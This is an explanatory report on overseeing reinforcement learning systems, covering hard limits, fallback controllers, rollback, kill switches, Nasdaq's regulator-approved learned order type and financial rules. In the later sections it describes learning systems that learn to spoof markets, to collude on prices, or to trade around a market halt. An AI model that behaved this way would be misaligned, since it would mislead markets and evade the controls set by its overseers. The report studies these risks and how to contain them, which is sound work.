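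According to Rawat, no single value of $\lambda$ suited every video and size target in YouTube's learned video compression. The developers instead trained the system to beat its own past results, judged first on how far it exceeded the target size and then on picture quality. In tests on about 3,000 video clips, the system exceeded the target on 20 percent, compared with 64 percent for the standard encoder. It went over by more than 5 percent on only 2 percent of clips. A slightly oversized video does little harm, but a bank could not rely on a position limit that failed one time in five.

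Firms can enforce a hard limit, which applies to every action, with software outside the learner that removes forbidden actions before the system chooses. For example, the software can block orders from a supplier that has gone out of business. AI Council's *Lessons From RL Systems That Looked Fine Until They Didn't*, a summary of a practitioner's talk, recommends this approach. It says that penalties alone fail to enforce hard limits, especially when conditions change, but gives no data.

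A cap of 1,000 shares per order still lets a trading system buy 100,000 shares in 100 orders, so the firm also needs a cap on its total position. That cap has to count orders still waiting in the market. If the cap is 10,000 shares and the system holds 9,000 and has outstanding orders for 800 more, it should be able to order at most another 200.

A firm can also limit how much a setting changes at each step, which prevents sudden jumps. It still needs a fixed upper limit, because small changes add up. For example, a price that rises by 10 percent every second more than doubles in eight seconds.

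Limits can also distort what the system learns. If a cap reduces an order from 900 kettles to 500, the firm should record both numbers. Otherwise the system will treat the results of ordering 500 as the results of ordering 900.

### Cooling two buildings

The cooling system chose twelve settings every five minutes, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. The engineers imposed 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings. They could guarantee that the system stayed within the 59 limits on settings, because software can check a setting before it takes effect. The system had to predict whether it would meet the sensor limits, because whether the water is still cold enough in 15 minutes, for example, also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

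At each step, the system generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the 59 limits. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and sensor readings for each combination. The system discarded a combination unless

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction for a reading, $\sigma$ measures how much the ten networks disagree, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ was 1. For example, if the limit is 45°F and the networks predict 44.6°F on average with a spread of 0.6, the total is 45.2 and the system discards that combination. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement between the networks. About 5 percent of the time it explored, but only among combinations that had passed the same checks.

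Turning a chiller on and off too often is bad for it, so the engineers allowed this at most once every two hours. Networks that predicted 15 minutes ahead could not forecast whether the building would need the chiller an hour later. The engineers therefore wrote ordinary rules to decide how many chillers should run and left the other settings to the learned system.

Luo and colleagues had considered penalties for breaking the sensor limits but found it very hard to get people to put a number on each breach. Writing down the limits was also difficult, because facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted and left the system with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. The engineers also compared the two controllers' decisions and found that the conventional one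 sometimes took useful actions that the rules barred the learned one from taking. They worked with Trane to relax those rules. In one of the trials, the learned system stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did.

The conventional controller remained the default, and the learned system could take over only after a building operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the learned system broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Trane or the DeepMind and Google team could also switch the learned system off if they were uncomfortable with its choices. After a manual shutdown, someone at Trane had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

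Google had used a similar arrangement in its data centres, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Software in the cloud chose the settings and checked them against the operators' limits, and the data centre's control system then checked them again against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, control passed gradually to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. Gamble and Gao report energy savings of about 30 percent and acknowledge that they gave up some savings by keeping the system within a narrow range. These safeguards would work the same way whether or not the system used reinforcement learning, which Rawat does not count as confirmed because the public descriptions also fit a system that predicts energy use and picks the best settings.

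Cooling is a relatively easy case. Temperatures change slowly, and the industry already had controllers that worked.

### Fallback, rollback and kill switches

A *fallback policy*, such as the conventional controller in the two buildings, is a simple, tested rule that takes over when the learned policy fails or people switch it off. *Rollback* means returning to an earlier saved version of the learned policy. A *kill switch* stops the system from acting at all.

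Rollback can be slow if the firm has to send the old version to many servers. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. A firm also has to save the limits that went with the old policy and the code that prepared its inputs, because the policy may not work properly without them. *What Broke & Why* recommends recording the version of the reward code too, so that people can still interpret old records after the reward changes.

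Rollback doesn't remove the cause of a problem. If Cursor had restored an earlier Composer but kept discarding broken tool calls, later training could have taught the model the same behavior again. The firm may also need to remove data that the faulty version produced. If a system learns continuously, the saved copy may be out of date. DiDi's location values change every ten seconds, so values saved on a quiet morning would poorly reflect conditions during the evening rush.

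Stopping can do harm of its own:

| System | What happens if it simply stops | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | The firm keeps a position that the system was about to sell | Allow only trades that reduce the position |
| Ride-hailing | Passengers wait with no driver assigned | Send the nearest free driver |
| Warehouse | Shelves empty once deliveries already on their way have sold | Order up to a fixed stock target |
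| Cooling | The building gets too warm | Hand over to the conventional controller |

Suppose a system has bought \$1 million of shares and plans to sell them within the hour. A kill switch that cancels all its orders leaves the firm holding the shares. If the price then falls by 3 percent, the firm loses \$30,000 because of the shutdown. A shutdown may also harm other people. In one of FMSB's illustrative scenarios, two dealers' learning systems react to the same event by withdrawing from the bond market together, which causes sharp price movements. Automatic shutdowns could have the same effect if many firms set them to respond to similar price falls.

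A fallback policy also has to work from whatever state the learned policy leaves the system in. In the cooling trials, the researchers excluded two hours of data after each handover because the previous controller's effects carried over. The controllers alternated daily, which also kept the conventional one in regular use. A fallback that hasn't been used for two years may depend on a supplier or a sensor that no longer exists. Firms can check whether it still works by deliberately switching to it at a quiet time.

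### When decisions take milliseconds

Nobody can review individual decisions at the speed of electronic trading. If a faulty system sends 1,000 orders a second and a supervisor takes ten seconds to notice and stop it, it will have sent 10,000 orders. Even with a cap of \$5,000 per order, these could add up to \$50 million. A position cap of \$2 million would limit the firm's exposure to that amount however slowly the supervisor reacted. But the system could still lose money by repeatedly buying at a high price and selling at a lower one, so the firm also needs automatic limits on total losses and on the number of orders per second.

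The supervisor's main work therefore takes place before and after trading. People choose the reward and the limits, decide which version to release, investigate automatic stops, and can decide whether the system restarts. It makes sense to let software stop a system without permission but require a person to restart it, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. The exceptions are systems that are dangerous to stop suddenly, which need a fallback that starts automatically.

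### What trading firms say they do

According to FMSB's review, trading systems that use AI remain subject to human supervision and intervention. At these speeds, people can supervise only limits and overall results. The limits outside the AI apply before an order reaches the market and can also cap losses. The law requires some controls of this kind, and Nasdaq sets its own limits on its learned order type, as the next section explains.

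FMSB expects complex models' decisions to become harder to explain, so it recommends more effort on monitoring what the models do. It also recommends that every system have a named owner of the code and a business owner who oversees how the firm uses the system. These owners should have alerts and a way to intervene.

Checks on individual orders cannot catch every problem. In the bond-market scenario, a learning system learns that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its other orders go through. This is a form of market manipulation called *spoofing*. Each order could be within the limits on price and size, because the offence is the pattern of placing and cancelling orders. In another part of the scenario, a system treats price movements that it caused as news about the market and trades faster in response. FMSB concludes that such systems need independent monitoring that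 looks for prohibited patterns.

FMSB also says that firms should be able to reproduce a model's outputs under the same conditions. If a policy learns continuously, the firm would have to save the exact version that made each decision, or enough information to rebuild it. FMSB acknowledges that highly autonomous systems would raise difficult questions about testing.

The review is good evidence of which controls trading firms consider normal. It is much weaker evidence of how well those controls work, because it gives no figures on how often the limits block an order, how many false alarms staff receive, or how long a shutdown takes.

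### Reward Reports

A supervisor who takes over a system needs to know what it maximises and why someone chose that reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard document for this purpose, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) set out its contents. A reward report describes the system's goal, the measures in the reward, and how the designers combined them. It also lists measures they left out of the reward but still want to watch, and explains why. The rest of the report covers known failures, the people affected, how they can contest a decision, and how the firm tested the system.

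A Reward Report differs from earlier AI documentation mainly in that it should change along with the system. The designers decide in advance how often to review it and which events require an earlier update, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. They record each change and the reason for it in a changelog. For Composer, Cursor might add an entry explaining why it now counts broken tool calls as failures.

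There is little evidence that companies have adopted Reward Reports. The 2023 paper's authors wrote its four example reports, on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project. Meta's designers helped with the BlenderBot report. The authors also planned a workshop where participants would write more examples. The project page has a template and a call for contributions but lists no company that uses the template. A Hugging Face online course teaches the method in *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, but a co-author of the proposal wrote that lesson.

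*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes a similar document for medical studies, an "evidence card" that would list every part of the reward, all the limits, and the people who helped to choose them. It would also state how far testing had gone, for example whether the system had only run on past records or had already influenced treatment. This too is a recommendation, but firms may keep comparable records privately, and any firm that can roll back a reward must have at least some of them.

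The Hugging Face lesson argues that the public has to document many of the most influential systems because companies develop them in private and with little regulation. Outsiders can describe a system's apparent goal and visible effects, but they cannot keep a changelog for a system like Composer unless the company tells them when it changes the reward.

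## How do regulators oversee a system that keeps changing?

Nasdaq, a US stock exchange, asked its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for permission to use a reinforcement learning system in December 2022 and received it in September 2023. The system retrains every week, so it could have gone through about 37 versions while the SEC considered the first. Approvals and tests cover the version that people examined, but a learning system keeps replacing that version. A regulator can examine each new version, which rules out frequent learning, or approve a set of limits and let the system change within them, as the SEC did.

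### What Nasdaq's system decides

The system controls a type of order called M-ELO (midpoint extended life order), meant for investors who care more about the price than about trading immediately. An M-ELO trades at the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer for a share, so if those are \$10.00 and \$10.02, it trades at \$10.01. It has to wait before it can trade. A short wait makes an investor less likely to buy at \$10.01 a moment before the midpoint drops to \$9.99, and so overpay by two cents. But an order that is still waiting can miss a seller who comes and goes.

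Nasdaq launched M-ELO in 2018 with a half-second wait. In 2020 it cut the wait to 10 milliseconds, after a study of past trades suggested that this would worsen results by only about a thousandth of one percent on average. Some customers still found the wait too long at times. A shorter fixed wait would have protected them less when prices were volatile, so Nasdaq built a system that adjusts the wait for each stock.

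The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) describes the new version, Dynamic M-ELO. Every 30 seconds, the system keeps a stock's wait the same or moves it up or down by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. The wait starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds and in normal conditions must stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds, which leaves only ten possible values. It takes at least three steps, or 90 seconds, to go from the starting value to the longest wait.

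The system earns a higher reward for raising the *fill rate*, the share of orders that lead to a trade, and for lowering the *mark-out*, which measures how far the price moves against the investor after the trade. It considers 142 types of data. For example, a wider gap between bids and offers tends to lengthen the wait, and larger trades tend to shorten it. Nasdaq trained the system in a simulation built from data for early 2022, using 380 of the 6,257 stocks with M-ELO orders. Those 380 accounted for about two thirds of M-ELO volume.

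A fixed rule overrides the learned policy when a stock's price becomes unusually unstable. Each time the best bid or offer changes, the software measures the midpoint's range over the last three seconds. If the range exceeds a threshold, the wait rises to 12 milliseconds for the next 750 milliseconds, and that period restarts if the price is still unstable at the next change. Orders also wait 12 milliseconds after a trading halt, or if the learned system fails to send a decision. This is a fallback policy in the sense used earlier.

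The threshold has a weakness. Nasdaq sets it each day at the level that would have marked about 1 percent of the previous trading day as unstable. In a calm week it might be three cents. After a day of panic it would be much higher, so a second day of equal panic would trigger the extra protection only about 1 percent of the time.

### What can change without approval

Nasdaq retrains the system outside trading hours, starting from the existing model. It discards the new version if it would do worse on the two goals. Between retrainings the policy is frozen, so the same market conditions lead to the same decision on Monday and on Thursday. The SEC's approval covers this whole procedure, and Nasdaq has to come back only for some changes:

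| Change | What Nasdaq must do |
|---|---|
| The 142 types of data | Get SEC approval |
| The two goals | Get SEC approval |
| The range of waits or the size of each step | Get SEC approval |
| The 30-second timing | Get SEC approval |
| The rules for the 12-millisecond wait in unstable markets | Get SEC approval |
| The weight the model learns to give each type of data | Nothing, unless it expects a large effect |
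| A retrained version that it expects to change fill rates or mark-outs by 10 percent or more | Alert traders before using it |

Nasdaq also keeps a copy of every version, which the SEC can ask to examine. The exchange publishes monthly figures on fill rates and mark-outs, and agreed to add figures on how often the waits change.

Those published figures matter because each alert compares a new version only with the one just before it, and so can miss a gradual change. If retraining made mark-outs 9 percent worse in each of four successive weeks, they would be 41 percent worse overall, but traders would receive no alert. Nasdaq could still release such versions if fill rates improved enough to offset the worse mark-outs. Also comparing each new version with one fixed older version would detect such gradual changes.

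### What outsiders objected to

Nasdaq provided much of this detail only in response to public criticism. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2023) records that Nasdaq amended its proposal in March 2023, after the first two comments, to list the 142 types of data, describe the retraining and say which changes it would bring back for approval.

The most persistent critic, R.T. Leuchtkafer, wrote four letters arguing, among other things, that Nasdaq would no longer be acting as an exchange. US rules expect an exchange to handle orders by established methods, while a broker may use judgement. With a retrained model, the same order in the same market could wait longer in August than in May, which Leuchtkafer considered a form of judgement. Nasdaq replied that a mathematical procedure with published goals is not judgement, and that it already used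 randomised timers to settle some near-simultaneous orders. The SEC agreed with Nasdaq because the method is fixed before each trading day and cannot vary until the next retraining.

That answer fits a policy that people replace once a week, but it would be harder to apply to a system that learned during the trading day.

Leuchtkafer also complained that Nasdaq's explanation was vague and relied on a technical paper that most traders would not understand. The SEC partly agreed, accepting that the model's complete details are, for most purposes, "not readily intelligible" and that predicting the exact wait for a stock at a given moment would be immensely difficult. It approved the system anyway because people can understand its goals, data and limits. That reasoning is probably sound when the only output is a wait of at most 2.5 milliseconds in normal conditions, but it would be much weaker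 for a system whose limits allowed serious harm.

Another dispute was about fairness. Nasdaq had compared results for the firms behind more than 95 percent of M-ELO activity and found no sign that the system favoured any of them. When Leuchtkafer asked about the remaining firms, Nasdaq tested them too. It found that their results varied more, but in simulation each would have had the same fill rate or a better one. The SEC does not mention these firms' mark-outs in its account of the second test.

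The SEC also considered whether traders could manipulate the waits. It thought this was unlikely to be profitable, partly because many of the inputs reflect the whole market and are hard for one trader to move. M-ELO trades also made up only about 0.12 percent of US stock trading by value in July 2023, so there was little to gain.

### How well it worked

Markets Media's *Nasdaq's AI Order Type Approved by SEC* (2023) repeats the advertised result, a combined improvement of more than 30 percent. The exact figure, 31.7 percent, is the sum of a 20.3 percent rise in fill rates and an 11.4 percent fall in mark-outs, both from simulations, so neither measure improved by 31.7 percent. For example, if 10 percent of orders had led to a trade and the price had then moved against the investor by one cent on average, the new figures would be about 12 percent and 0.89 cents.

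The headline figure compares the new system with a fixed wait of 10 milliseconds. Every normal wait under the new system is at least four times shorter, and shorter waits alone would probably raise fill rates, so the figure cannot show how much of the gain came from learning. A comparison with a fixed wait of 1.25 milliseconds would be more informative.

Nasdaq finished introducing the system in the second quarter of 2024. Basar (2024), in *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*, reports that Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, then told investors that volumes and fill rates had each risen by 20 percent. The fill-rate figure is close to the simulated one, but Basar gives no comparison period. There is also no live figure for mark-outs, the measure most likely to worsen with shorter waits. Basar also writes that Nasdaq constantly fine-tunes "the data points and their weightings".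 Nasdaq needs approval to use new types of data but not to change the weights, so the phrase may just be loose wording.

### Rules for firms that trade

Nasdaq needed approval because it is an exchange changing its own rules. A hedge fund that retrains a trading policy normally asks no regulator first. Other rules apply to it, and they deal with change in different ways:

| Rules | What they cover | What happens when the system changes |
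|---|---|---|
| SEC review of exchange rules | Order types on US exchanges | The exchange seeks approval for changes outside the agreed limits |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Software that sets the terms of orders | The firm retests after each material change |
| US market access rule | Orders that brokers send to exchanges | The broker's limits apply to every version |
| Bank model-risk guidance | Models that banks use | The bank checks the model again after a material change |
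| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Listed uses, including some task allocation | Changes planned in the original assessment need no new one |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Dispatch and similar systems on work platforms | The platform informs workers before changes that affect their conditions |

The main EU law is the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, known as MiFID II, with a detailed technical standard called RTS 6. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that the law covers trading in which a computer automatically decides individual features of an order, such as its price or timing. It does not cover software that only chooses where to send an order. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* adds that a system supervised by a person is still covered if the software determines those features. A learning system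 that splits up a pension fund's share sale is therefore covered. Ordinary spot currency trading is not, because spot currency is not a financial instrument under the directive, so the rules would not cover much of what the currency dealer in FMSB's scenario does.

The European Securities and Markets Authority, or ESMA (2026), published a briefing in February to help national supervisors apply these rules consistently. In it, ESMA interpreted "material change" broadly, though the briefing did not change the law. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the term includes any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. The firm has to test the algorithm again after each such modification, approve the modification and record the time.

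Taken literally, this would include almost every update to a learned policy, since learning is meant to change behaviour. A bank that retrains weekly could also test weekly. A system that updated every minute of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day would need 510 tests a day. The obvious way to comply is to freeze the policy during trading. A firm might instead argue that the algorithm is the learning procedure together with its limits, so an update within those limits is not a material change. That would resemble the SEC's approach to Nasdaq, but the firm itself would be deciding what counts as material.

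Tests after each change also have to cover how a system trades, as well as how much activity it can handle. ESMA expects firms to show that their systems can cope with twice the number of messages or trades of the previous six months. A system could pass that test and still trade badly in a crisis, because the test measures capacity. RTS 6 separately requires firms to test that an algorithm will not contribute to disorderly markets, and CMS notes that firms with highly complex trading may need more extensive tests.

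The Dutch markets authority, the AFM, plans to look closely at these decisions. The AFM's *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) calls for firms to define a material change consistently and make sure their algorithms are explainable and auditable. Firms must already assess their own systems every year, and the AFM said it would ask some of them for their reports in the third quarter of 2026. It has also reduced routine notifications, so firms now tell the AFM when they start or stop algorithmic trading in the Netherlands but no longer send updates in between. This makes the yearly reports more important for a system that changes a lot.

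The UK kept its own version of the EU standards after leaving the union and is now rewriting parts of it. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes a proposal to move the standard for trading venues, such as exchanges, into the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator. This standard is separate from RTS 6, which applies to the firms that trade on those venues. The FCA expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027.

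In the United States, the SEC's 2010 market access rule avoids the problem of changing software versions because its checks apply to orders, however the trading software chose them. A broker that sends orders to an exchange must block any order that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that looks like an error. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year. The rule works equally well for a fixed formula and for a policy that changed a second ago. But it mainly protects against excessive losses and obvious mistakes, and does little to catch manipulation.

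Banks also follow guidance on *model risk*, the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or that people misuse. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator asked banks to have each model checked by people who did not build it, to monitor it in use, and to repeat the checks after material changes. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar principles since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. This oversight covers a bank's currency dealing as well as its share trading, but not an independent hedge fund that uses identical software.

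### Rules for dispatch and logistics

The EU AI Act has the clearest provision on systems that keep learning. Before selling or using a high-risk system, a developer must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the system continues to learn, changes the developer planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The SEC took a similar approach with Nasdaq, but under the Act developers carry out many of the assessments themselves. They must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into the system's later inputs, the kind of feedback loop described earlier.

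The provision applies only to high-risk uses, and the list of those uses includes neither trading nor stock ordering. It does include allocating work based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics. A dispatch system that favours drivers who rarely decline trips would probably qualify, but one that considers only where drivers are and where passengers want to go might not. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

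The EU's Platform Work Directive covers ride-hailing and delivery platforms more directly. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must tell workers which main factors their automated systems consider and how much each one counts, and must update this information before making changes that affect working conditions. At least every two years, they must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

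Telling workers how much each factor counts is harder when the system itself changes how much they count. In DiDi's design, the weight on location value rises during the day. A European platform with a similar schedule could publish it, because people set it in advance. But a list of the location values would quickly go out of date, so the platform would do better to explain where the values come from and what could make them fall. Nasdaq's approval did not require it to publish its learned weights, so the disclosure rules for dispatch go further than those for the exchange.

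Stock-ordering systems face the least outside oversight of this kind, although they make some of the largest decisions. Even if Alibaba used DeepStock in Europe, none of the rules above would require it to get approval to change the system's reward. The oversight differs because a retailer that orders badly loses its own money first, while an exchange that sets bad waiting times harms its customers. But bad orders can also hurt suppliers and shoppers, who have no equivalent of Nasdaq's alerts.

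### When nobody intended the harm

Suppose a trading system learns to spoof, like the one in FMSB's bond-market scenario. It places a large buy order, the price rises, and it sells its holdings at the higher price before cancelling the order. The system learns only that such orders are profitable. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) uses a similar example and stresses that the model does not assess whether its orders mislead anyone.

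Whether this is illegal depends partly on how the law defines the offence. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits behaviour that gives false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of an investment, and a regulator can impose penalties without proving that anyone meant to mislead. US futures law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before it trades. A prosecutor would struggle to show that intention if no employee knew what the policy had learned.

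A regulator may find it easier to bring a case over the firm's controls. RTS 6 requires firms to test and monitor their trading algorithms, keep records, and ensure that the algorithms do not behave in unintended ways. A firm can break these rules through carelessness, so claiming that nobody intended the spoofing would be little help. If staff receive an alert about the pattern in March and leave the policy running in April, the firm will also find it hard to call April's trades an accident.

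The AFM holds that firms remain fully accountable for the outcomes of their systems, however complex, and ESMA takes the same view of software that a firm buys from someone else. This establishes who is responsible for a system, but not which outcomes are unlawful. For collusion to be unlawful, competition law in the EU and the United States generally requires an agreement or some other form of coordination between firms. Two firms whose programs separately learn to keep prices high, as in the simulations described earlier, may have neither agreed nor coordinated, so there may be no offence even though customers pay more and each firm accepts responsibility for its own software.

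A regulator could try to close this gap by banning certain results, such as prices far above the competitive level. But it would need to know that level, which is easy to calculate in a simulation and very hard to establish in a real market. It could also look for signs of the mechanism. For example, it could ask firms to run saved versions of their software and check whether a competitor's price cut sets off a period of punishment. This test would be possible only if the firms had kept the right versions.

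The AFM proposes that firms keep, at a minimum, every model version, a history of retraining, a log of changes to the objective and a log of human interventions. Nasdaq already had to save its model versions. The log of changes to the objective would be an important addition, because a change in the reward can explain why a harmless policy began to spoof. The AFM also warns that later training can weaken safeguards that worked at release, so firms should be able to show that those safeguards still work after each retraining.

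The AFM suggests that each software agent that trades on its own should have a named person or company as its sponsor, and that any agent it creates should share its legal status. The AFM describes such trading as a future possibility and says that fully autonomous agents are not widespread in today's markets. Its report is exploratory and invites debate, and none of these suggestions is yet a rule. The AFM's idea of giving well-governed systems more predictable treatment and examining opaque ones more closely seems particularly hard to carry out, because much of the evidence about which is which would come from the firms.

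### Stopping a whole market

Holding individual firms accountable does not help much when every system follows its rules but their combined behavior causes a crash. The AFM therefore asks whether authorities need additional powers to act if interactions between models disrupt a market, but it does not say what those powers would be.

In *Agents of change*, a speech at a central banking conference in June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (Breeden, 2026). She also said that relying on a person to approve every action of an autonomous agent is unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026) describes the speech as a change after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. Members of Parliament had pressed the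 Bank to do more, and in January the Treasury Committee said that the approach of the Bank and the FCA exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly.

Breeden raised the stop as a research question and gave no date or design for it. The Bank is studying it through simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The project she cites uses agents built on language models. In the simulated investment fund described earlier, language models and Q-learning investors behaved very differently, so results for one may be a poor guide to the other.

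Markets already have automatic halts, but these react to prices. In the United States, trading in all stocks pauses if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 percent from the previous day's close. According to the AFM, a false social media post about tariffs spread through the market in April 2025. Within minutes the index swung from 4.7 percent down to 3.4 percent up, and it fell back when the White House denied the story. The AFM blames fast algorithmic reactions, though it does not separate them from those of human traders. The market-wide halt was not triggered because the index was never 7 percent down during that swing.

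A stop aimed at faulty AI would need a different trigger and a way to identify which orders to stop. EU trading venues already require their members to mark orders that come from algorithms, but the mark does not show whether the algorithm learns. An authority that wanted to halt only learning systems would need more information in advance. Halting every algorithm would be simpler, but it would also stop firms that were using ordinary software to reduce their risk. Learning systems might also adapt to the stop itself. If a system has learned that it cannot sell once a halt begins, it may sell faster as the trigger approaches and make the halt more likely.

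Some of the risk may come from suppliers, which trading rules do not directly cover. If many firms rent the same model, a single faulty update could affect them all at once. The UK has a separate regime for suppliers critical to the financial system. Insurance Journal reports that the Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry in April for not committing to include major AI and cloud companies in that regime by the end of 2026.

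Breeden also asked whether trading agents could have public goals built into their objectives, so that fewer crises would need a stop. This would bring back the problem of choosing a reward. For example, a penalty for moving the price might discourage a fund from dumping its holdings, but it might also teach a dealer's system to leave the market whenever prices fall quickly, which is when sellers most need buyers.
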